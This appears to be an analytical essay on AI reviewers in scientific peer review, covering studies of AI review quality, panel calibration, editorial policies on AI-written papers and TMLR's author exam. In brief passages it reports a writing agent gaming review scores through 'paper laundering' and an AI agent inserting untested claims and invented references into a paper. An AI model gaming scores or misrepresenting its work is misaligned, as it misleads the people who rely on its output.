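Two studies from October 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about AI reviewers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews of the same drafts by Claude Opus 4.8. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to advise professors on papers before they submit them. Claude reviewed each draft twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with tailored instructions and web search.

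*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that a second model, GPT-5.5, compared the reviews with their sources hidden and picked the AI review every time. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI was involved, chose it 26 times out of 30. Factual mistakes about the paper were roughly a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and no AI review cited an invented source.

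GPT-5.5's unanimous preference is weak evidence on its own, because models tend to favor AI-written text. But GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI reviews when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. The editors' choices are harder to attribute to this bias, although 30 judgments by three people is a small sample.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript. The weakest model caught 17.0% of the flaws and the strongest caught 60.5%.

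| | King and Worthington | Hamroun |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Unpublished drafts | Articles that had passed peer review |
| What the model had to do | Help the author improve the draft | Review the article and recommend a decision |
| Standard | A paid expert's review of the same draft | The journal's decision, and a known flaw |
| Main result | Editors preferred 26 of 30 AI reviews | Harsh, inconsistent verdicts and many missed flaws |
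| Question it can't settle | Would the AI make the right decision? | Would the comments help the author? |

Both studies can be right, because a review can give excellent advice and a useless recommendation. *AI as a peer reviewer* found both at a cardiology journal. All 41 AI reviews recommended major revision or rejection, while the human reviewers' recommendations ranged from rejection to acceptance. Yet editors gave the AI reviews a higher average score for quality, 13.2 against 11.4 for the human reviews.

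Hamroun's 75.6% is not an error rate, though. The articles had already been revised, and a reviewer who asks for more work may not think the result is wrong. Leading journals also publish flawed papers. The disagreement among the models is a bigger problem, since one recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another did so for all of them. They can't both be well calibrated, and a recommendation given to every paper has a likelihood ratio of 1.

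Human reviewers miss flaws too. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* mentions an experiment in which researchers put nine significant errors into reports of medical trials. Human reviewers found three of the nine on average, and nearly a quarter of them found one or none. The models were tested on different flaws, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a model that catches 60.5% may well be better than a typical human reviewer, while one that catches 17% probably isn't.

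### Reading the criticisms and ignoring the score

An AI review usually contains both criticisms and a score, but the score is a poor way to sort submissions because it may barely fall when a paper's evidence gets worse. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested this by damaging papers and measuring the change in score. Planting five numbers that contradicted the rest of the paper lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Removing the experiments and every table lowered the score from Claude Opus by about 6 points and the score from Claude Sonnet by about 2.5, and didn't lower the score from Claude Haiku at all.

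More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers. *PaperAnchor* treats this as a sign that the models had found the errors. That seems too generous, because the count includes reviews that quoted a number only in their summary, and a reviewer can repeat a figure without noticing that it is wrong. The scores are alarming either way. A writing agent that keeps any revision that raises its score has almost no incentive to keep the evidence, and the paper-laundering experiment showed how easily such an agent can raise a score.

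Faulty reasoning may affect automatic reviews even less than missing evidence does. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) tested a range of automatic reviewers on papers whose results, interpretations and claims were no longer consistent with each other. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

AI scores can also be too high overall. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two older open-weight models review 165 papers from ICLR 2026. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Working from the text alone, the models gave all three groups averages between 7.0 and 7.2. Those averages are all above an acceptance threshold of 6, whereas the harshest of Hamroun's models would have sent every article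 back.

The same two models caught 12.1% of 145 planted errors. Adding one sentence that told them to check figures against the results and tables raised this to 22.2%. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. Newer models are probably better, but a venue should at least check whether an AI reviewer received everything it comments on.

AI reviewers may misjudge papers partly because of what models associate with quality. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) searched two small models for internal patterns that predict how often a paper gets cited. Several of the most useful patterns responded to survey papers or to the names of popular technologies, neither of which makes a result sound. The study doesn't show that models rely on these patterns when they review papers, but if they did, their scores would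 reward fashionable topics.

### AI reviews at AAAI-26 and TMLR

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

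The system examined the paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps. It could run code to test the mathematics and could search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. On published papers with planted weaknesses, it found substantially more of them than a model simply asked for a review.

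Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, rating reviews from −2 to +2. The AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. Respondents also found them more likely to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22). Participation was voluntary and everyone could see which review came from the AI, so some ratings may reflect attitudes to AI. The survey measured opinions of the reviews, not whether their criticisms were correct.

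Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have had trouble finding, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. This is a good argument for using both AI and human reviewers. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The review may have repeated what they already knew, or they may have ignored it.

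TMLR limits its AI reviews to soundness, which fits the journal's rules. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, TMLR considers it most important that accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims. Authors whose evidence falls short can add more or claim less. The second criterion is whether some readers would be interested in the paper and whether it communicates its findings clearly. TMLR tells reviewers who are unsure whether anyone would be interested to assume that someone would.

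The division makes sense given the evidence so far. Models have shown little sign of sharing experts' taste in research, but they can recalculate a table or run code. Wilder, writing as a NeurIPS area chair in *What’s next for machine learning peer review?*, says that models now assess soundness better than the average review does. That is a modest standard, since Wilder finds most reviews of little help in deciding on a paper. Soundness also includes the reasoning that Dycke and Gurevych's automatic reviewers failed to judge, so a person still needs to check the inferences even when an AI review is favorable.

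### Calibrating a panel

A venue can measure its own panel's accuracy by mixing in items it already knows to be flawed or sound. It can't take that accuracy from any of these studies, because its submissions, instructions and judges are different. *Sensitivity* is the share of flawed items that the panel rejects, and *specificity* is the share of sound items that it passes. In the rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile, s is specificity and f is 1 minus sensitivity.

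The sound items could be results that other laboratories have reproduced or theorems that a computer has checked. The flawed ones can be copies of similar items with one defect planted in each. Someone outside the panel should confirm that the defect breaks the core claim and that a careful reader could find it. No judge should see both the original and the flawed version of an item. The items should also be too recent to appear in the models' training data, which is why Alharbi used papers submitted after the two models' training data ended.

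The writing quality of test items should vary independently of their flaws. If every sound item is well written and every flawed one is clumsy, a panel can get a perfect score by judging style. For AI-generated research, the most useful test items are sound results that are badly written and flawed results that are well written.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a venue mixes in 40 items of each kind:

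| | Panel passes | Panel rejects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sound items | 32 | 8 | Specificity 80% |
| 40 flawed items | 12 | 28 | Sensitivity 70% |

If this panel reviewed 1,000 real submissions with a base rate of 10%, it would pass 80 of the 100 sound ones and 270 of the 900 unsound ones, so 23% of what it passed would be sound. Of its 650 rejections, 20 (3%) would be sound. The panel is therefore useful for choosing what to check next, but far too weak to decide acceptance alone. With a base rate of 50%, 73% of the submissions it passed would be sound, even though the panel had not improved.

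The test also gives imprecise estimates because it used only 40 items of each kind. The true specificity could be anywhere from about 64% to 91%, and the sensitivity from 53% to 83%. The share of passed submissions that are sound would be only 13% if both were at the low end and 38% if both were at the high end.

A panel can also reject a flawed item without finding its flaw. Since this one rejects 20% of sound items, it would probably reject about 8 of the 40 flawed ones even if it noticed none of the planted defects. The venue should therefore also count how often a review identifies the defect. Alharbi gave credit only if a review identified where the error was and what was wrong, with a quotation as evidence.

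The choice of defects matters too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first errors it tried were so basic that the models found them immediately, and making good ones required deleting text as well as changing it. In the final test, the best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30 and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which leave no wrong sentence to point at. A paper might, for example, leave out how the researchers assigned people to groups.

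The pooled result makes a panel of different models look attractive, but the test didn't count false alarms. Suppose that three reviewers each catch 60% of flawed items and pass 80% of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The rule for combining their votes then makes a big difference:

| The panel rejects an item if | Flawed items rejected | Sound items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer objects | 94% | 51% |
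| At least two reviewers object | 65% | 90% |

Rejecting on any objection throws out about half of the good work. It is better to have a person check each serious objection on the pooled list, since a wrong objection then wastes only the checker's time. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested how well twelve reviewer systems caught 357 errors planted in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and how often they raised false alarms on clean copies. They also separated the results for errors in mathematics, numbers and citations, so a venue could assign each kind of check to the system that does it best.

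Real reviewers are not independent either. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that the share of criticisms repeated between reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Pairs of reviews that a detector attributed to AI overlapped more than pairs that it didn't, although similar wording may explain some of the difference. Three copies of one model will therefore catch fewer flaws together than the table suggests, so combining different models and at least one person is better.

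Calibrating an AI reviewer on 80 test items would cost less than $80 at AAAI's price of under $1 per paper, not counting the work of preparing the items. A venue can therefore repeat the calibration whenever it changes the model or the instructions. On a human panel, each member would have to read 80 extra items, which a small journal might have to spread over a year.

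## Deciding what happens to a sound idea in poor form

A calibrated panel can estimate whether a core claim is sound. The venue still has to decide whether readers can use the text, and whether anyone will explain the work and correct it later. Reviewers often merge these decisions into a single "reject", so the author can't tell whether the theorem is false, the English is bad, or the editor doubts that a person has read the paper.

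### Three verdicts

| Verdict | Question | How to find out | What can repair a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Does the evidence support the core claim? | Test the claim | New evidence, or a weaker claim |
| Fitness | Can the intended readers follow the text? | Ask one of them to restate the claim and the setup | Rewriting |
| Responsibility | Can someone explain the work and correct it? | Question the author | More study, or another person who can answer for it |

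A submission can pass any of these and fail the others. Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality was sound and he could answer for it, but other experts found the text hard to follow. Price's ChatGPT proof of Erdős problem 1196 was also sound, but it was badly explained and Price couldn't verify it. One author in TMLR's August interviews answered every question about a paper whose main result was wrong.

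A reviewer who can't follow a text can't judge its claim, and should record the claim as "not assessed". If the reviewer writes "unsound" instead, the next editor to see the claim will assume somebody tested it.

### Four outcomes

When the claim is sound and the author can answer for it, the editor can accept the idea and have it rewritten. The author should do the rewriting, with or without a model, and somebody should compare the two versions, because a rewrite can change the claim. Other authors could copy how Avasthi wrote the objection to arXiv's submission cap. Avasthi had Claude organize a list of grievances and ideas into a post, then argued with it and revised the draft wherever they disagreed, so Avasthi can still defend the argument.

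When a claim fails as written but looks repairable, the editor can return the work and name the exact defect. TMLR did this for the interviewed author who answered every question correctly. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, the author admitted the error, and the journal allowed a new submission that corrected it or narrowed the claim. The journal did not allow the other nine papers to be resubmitted.

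Sometimes the idea is good but the person who sent it can't answer for it. Someone else can then take it over with credit, as the experts did with problem 1196, where Price is a co-author of the resulting paper. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers, one referee says that AI-written submissions often contain an interesting idea that deserves a good paper. (About half of them, by this referee's count, argue that an AI can't know anything.)

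A referee can't write up an idea from a confidential manuscript without the submitter's permission. The referee should request it through the editor and agree on credit before starting work. Whoever takes over the idea also has to check all of it, because the submitter can't.

The last option is to reject the work because the claim is wrong, or because repairing it would take more time than it is worth. A venue can also reject a sound result for being too easy. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the journal will treat research that takes only a few generic prompts as a class project, which falls below its bar. The rejection letter should make clear that this is a judgment about the value of the result.

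### The case for refusing poor work

Everyone who opens a muddled paper loses time working it out, although its author could often fix it once. On August 28, 2026, TMLR added clear communication to its acceptance criteria for a similar reason. Under the rule, a paper with potentially useful findings fails if human readers can't determine what problem it addresses or how the experiments worked. TMLR tells reviewers to count a presentation problem only if it materially impedes understanding, so an ugly sentence isn't enough to fail a paper. The editors predict that a fully AI-generated paper is unlikely to pass "with current AI systems", but a clear one could in principle meet the criterion.

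In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026), Munger, a social scientist and journal editor, guesses that finding reviewers, collecting their reports and reaching a decision takes about 20 times as long as a desk rejection. If a desk rejection takes Reiter's 10 to 15 minutes, the full process takes the editor about three to five hours, not counting the reviewers' time. If 5 of every 100 muddled papers were sound, an editor who sent all 100 to review would spend roughly 70 to 100 hours for each sound paper.

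Reiter edits TACL, a journal on language processing that in some months rejects two thirds of its submissions without review. A second editor checks all of these decisions except those about formatting. Reiter supports rejecting any paper that cites work that doesn't exist, whatever the citation was for. Puerto, a reviewer, makes the same case in *We Need to Desk Reject More and Faster*. Of 12 papers that Puerto received for recent conferences and workshops, 4 had invented references or broke the submission rules. Puerto sees no reason for reviewers to clean up a model's errors if the authors didn't bother to. But Puerto had heard nothing five days after reporting two papers that clearly deserved rejection without review, so a strict rule saves little time if editors are slow to apply it.

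The other argument is that leniency invites more bad work. Reiter says that careers reward the number of papers, so people submit many in the hope that a few get through. But stricter reviewing may not discourage them much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accepted paper is worth 400 hours of effort to its author. If a paper takes 200 hours to write, the effort is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is at least 50%. If a model reduces the work to 2 hours, a 0.5% chance is enough. A venue that cuts the acceptance rate of such papers from 5% to 2% would publish fewer of them, but submitting them would still be worth the effort.

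Caps and bans are better deterrents because authors have more to lose with each attempt. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, as 404 Media reported. After that year, according to Research Information, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described milder terms to CERN Courier in July. Authors can ask for reinstatement, only some of them must present peer-reviewed work, and three such papers typically end the restriction. arXiv usually holds all consenting co-authors responsible, though it would not suspend a collaboration of thousands because one member posted a paper without clearance.

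Dietterich's reason for the ban is that if the authors didn't check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". This makes sense for claims that rest on the authors' word, such as the results of an experiment that nobody else saw. It is too strong for claims that readers can check themselves, such as a proof or a bug report with a reproducer. But arXiv doesn't promise such checks, and its staff and moderators are already busy. Boboris reports that September's 40,363 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. A rule about authors' conduct therefore suits arXiv better than it would suit a journal with reviewers.

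Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted anyone could enforce it at scale. The ban will also mostly catch people who leave obvious traces. A fraudster who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references is unlikely to be caught, even if every number in the paper is made up.

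### Munger and the question of origin

In two months, Munger received three requests to review papers that he considers largely or substantially AI-generated. The authors had disclosed their AI use inadequately or not at all, and the editors told him they would not act. He proposes that editors reject such papers for bad prose without mentioning AI in the letter. Taken literally, this rule concerns whether a paper is fit to publish, and it would apply equally to a person who writes badly.

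Much of the essay does depend on whether AI wrote the work, though. Munger recognizes the three papers as AI work by feel ("I can tell"), and he criticizes their writing and missing disclosures, not their findings. He finds it plausible that every academic article should go through Pangram. He would let journals decide what to do with the score, and allows that some might accept 100% AI text.

If an editor rejects a paper because they suspect AI wrote it, but criticizes only the prose, the author can revise the sentences but can't answer the suspicion. Editors can check their motives by asking whether they would reject the same page from a colleague who had written it unaided. If they wouldn't, they are applying a rule about AI and should say so. In 2026, ICLR used detectors only to choose which papers its area chairs should examine, and it acted only if they found concrete evidence, such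 as an invented reference.

Munger's own special issue of the journal JQD has a better rule. The editors allow AI at every stage and assume authors use it, but authors must verify and approve the outputs, which "must actually be good". This rule covers both fitness and responsibility, and nobody has to guess who wrote a sentence.

### The case for publishing sound work from any source

Peter Singer, a philosopher and co-editor of the Journal of Controversial Ideas, defends publishing AI-generated articles in a November 2026 column that Your Democracy reposted as *why reject the best?* He argues that journals exist to advance knowledge, so if the best human and AI reviewers agree that an article does this, he sees no reason to reject it because a model wrote it. People who claim such an article as their own work misrepresent what they did, but Singer points out that this is a reason to object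 to hiding the article's origin, not to publishing it.

Singer's remedy is to have contributors state whether they were an author, a co-author with people or AI, a prompter whose specific prompt led to the article, or a "corresponding agent" who only submitted it and dealt with the editors. The journal would check the stated role against a detector and publish the role and the detector's estimate. He limits the argument to philosophy and related fields, and stresses that the proposal is not his journal's policy.

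In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published a mostly AI-written article to start a debate about what counts as scholarship (Linacre, 2026, *Philosophically speaking*). It caused a minor furor. In the Daily Nous discussion, Brian Earp, who edits *JME Practical Bioethics*, says his journal is preparing a special issue on when publishing such work would be acceptable.

Singer disagrees with Reiter and TMLR less than it may seem. He expects reviewers to filter out poorly written or imprecise articles, so he is defending only good articles written by models. He and Reiter disagree about whether a good article needs a human author, because Reiter believes that TACL is for papers written by people.

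People who want to refuse poor work can reply to Singer that reviewers need hours of reading to agree on an article's merits, and that those hours are scarce. The difficult cases are also less obvious than slop. In *The unwritten and the unread*, Sag reports reading 60 to 80 submissions to two legal roundtables last year. Only one seemed to be pure slop, but many others showed signs of careless AI drafting. Sag asks how much work authors should do before they ask anyone to read a paper, a question Singer doesn't answer in the column.

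Defenders of sound work may reply that an editor can refuse the text without rejecting the claim. A bad abstract may take an afternoon to fix, but a correct result can go unnoticed for years, as Royen's nearly did. Reiter concedes that a short look at content most disadvantages unusual papers, such as interdisciplinary ones or those with a radically different approach, and that these may be more useful than incremental ones.

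Which reply is stronger depends mainly on how easily the claim can be separated from the text. If a security report has four pages of padding and a ten-line program that crashes the software, the maintainer needs only the program. Alpöge's original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far too long to read, but Lean's community still certified it within a day. In philosophy, the argument consists largely of the wording, and a muddled paper may have no definite claim to rescue. Refusing unclear text therefore loses little in philosophy but could do real harm in software security. An experimental paper falls in between, because its data may be fine but nobody can interpret them without knowing how the experiment worked.

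Editors can also return the work to the author by refusing the text after 15 minutes and asking for a one-sentence claim, a readable description of the setup and the files behind the main result. Sending these takes the author little time, and the editor loses even less if the author doesn't reply.

### What an author interview measures

From January 2027, TMLR will ask some authors to pass an interview at the desk-rejection stage, before full review, to test whether they can answer for their work. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on only eight papers in the August trial, according to 机器之心, so the journal will use an automated exam called greCAPTCHA.

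*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam designed to measure the *capacity to verify*, the knowledge and reasoning an author needs to assess their own contribution to a paper. The author uploads the paper and describes that contribution, and a language model writes the questions and the grading rubric. Some questions ask which of several versions of a fact the paper reports. Others ask why the authors made a choice that the paper doesn't justify, what a background concept means, or under what conditions the method would stop working. The author answers under supervision.

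The team tested it on 31 researchers, mostly doctoral students. Each had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about one of their own papers, and another 15 minutes to answer eight about an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before. They averaged 49.7 points out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones.

Payan and colleagues summarize the separation with the *AUC*, the area under a curve that shows how the two kinds of error trade off at every possible pass mark. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen test about a person's own paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen test about an unfamiliar paper, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The exam's AUC was 0.90, so the own-paper test scored higher in about 865 of the 961 possible pairs. Without the multiple-choice questions, which people could answer by searching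 the PDF, the AUC rose to 0.934.

A journal has to choose one pass mark, so an AUC of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the exam's verdicts would be right. Payan and colleagues estimate that the exam would, at best, wrongly flag around 20% of real authors. Their study had only 31 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 38%.

How often a flag is mistaken depends on whom the journal interviews. Suppose the exam flags 90% of the people who can't answer for their papers (an invented figure). If 10 of 100 interviewed authors can't, it flags 9 of them and 18 of the 90 genuine authors, so two thirds of the flags are mistakes. If 40 can't, it flags 36 of them and 12 of the 60 genuine authors, so a quarter of the flags are mistakes. TMLR will probably be closer to the second case, since three of the seven authors Shah interviewed couldn't answer basic questions.

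Many of the false alarms came from the grading. Of the 31 participants, 23 were unsure how much detail the exam expected, and 16 disagreed with some of their grades. One protested "I made this up myself" after the grader rejected an explanation of something the participant had devised. Three were asked about work their co-authors had done. Three raised concerns about people who read or write English slowly, who are also at a disadvantage when editors judge papers by their prose. Payan and colleagues recommend clearer questions, more flexible grading and a way to contest the results. They also warn against treating a failed exam by itself as proof of a violation.

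People can also prepare for the exam, with mixed results. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another, who worked in a related area, prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6, almost the same as the 53.1 on their own. The second result is a failure if the exam is meant to prove who wrote a paper, but not if it is meant to find someone who can answer for the paper, because a person who understands the work that well can explain it to readers and probably correct it.

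Even a perfect version of the exam wouldn't show that a paper is right. Payan and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't establish that the author checked anything or that the work is correct. A knowledgeable author can also invent data. Nor does a low score show that a paper is bad. People scored badly on the unfamiliar papers because they hadn't written them, even though the researchers chose those papers partly for their apparent quality. A journal should therefore use the exam only for the verdict on responsibility. If the claim is important and the submitter fails, the editor can look for someone else to take it over.

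Shah is both an editor-in-chief of TMLR and a co-author of the greCAPTCHA study. An independent test would be useful before other journals adopt the exam, ideally with people who have a real incentive to cheat.

### One submission from arrival to verdict

Suppose a student sends a small journal a 24-page paper written by an AI agent, with two wrong references and the phrase "a holistic paradigm for diagnostic synergy" in the abstract. The paper has a surprising result on page 9. The agent trained two programs to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital and tested them on 1,000 X-rays from another. The program that used images shrunk to a quarter of their width was right 84% of the time, while the one that used full-size images was right only 78% of the time. More detail seems to have made the program worse. This example and its numbers are invented.

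| Step | Time | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the claim | 5 min | Bad abstract, but a specific claim that would matter if true | Continue |
| Check the references | 10 min | Two are wrong, and the claim depends on neither | Continue and list them for correction |
| Ask for the files | 5 min | Images, code, answers and logs arrive the same day | Continue |
| Rescore the answers | 30 min | 840 and 780 correct, as reported | Continue |
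| Check fairness and leakage | 90 min | Equal tuning, and no test image in the training data | Continue |
| Try a third hospital | 120 min | 81% with small images, 77% with full-size ones | Sound for these two test hospitals |
| Question the student | 20 min | Can explain the experiment, but not the paper's theory of why it works | Remove the theory |
| Check the rewrite | 20 min | Clear abstract, correct references, no theory | Accept |

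The editor identifies what each defect affects. One of the two wrong references names the wrong authors for a real paper. The other, in a list of general reading, cites a survey that doesn't exist. The claim doesn't depend on either reference.

Rescoring also helps show whether the gain could be luck. The two programs gave different verdicts on 160 of the 1,000 images. The small-image program was right on 110 of these and the full-size one on 50. If they were equally good, each should have been right on about 80, with a standard deviation of √(160 × ¼) = 6.3. The small-image program's 110 is 4.7 standard deviations above 80, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. On the third hospital's 600 images, the gain is smaller, at 2.4 standard deviations above an even split.

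The paper also claims that full-size images mislead the program because they reveal which scanner took them. None of the experiments tests this, and the student admits that the agent added it. The editor asks the student to remove the claim and limit the abstract to the result at the two test hospitals. After five hours of work, the editor concludes that the narrowed claim is sound, the original text was unfit and the student can answer for what remains, and so accepts the idea and has the text rewritten.

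If the folder of shrunken training images had also contained 400 of the 1,000 test images with their correct answers, the abstract, the references and the 84% would be the same, and rescoring would still give 840 and 780. The editor would notice the problem only when the leakage check compared the training files with the test files.

The small-image program was right on 384 (96%) of the 400 images it had been trained on. On the other 600, it was right on 456 (76%), while the full-size program was right on 468 (78%). The gain has disappeared, even though the small-image program had the advantage of training on images from the test hospital. The editor rejects the paper after 2 hours and 20 minutes and sends the student the list of 400 images so the student can confirm the problem.

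Under Reiter's principle on invented references, the editor would have rejected both versions after 15 minutes. Suppose ten such papers arrive, one like the first version and nine like the second. An editor who applies the principle strictly would spend two and a half hours and miss the sound result, while one who checks everything would find it after 26 hours of work. If five of the nine students with leaked images never send their files, the checking time falls to 16 hours. A volunteer editor might still prefer the strict policy, but a hospital that uses such a program would probably want somebody to spend the 16 hours.
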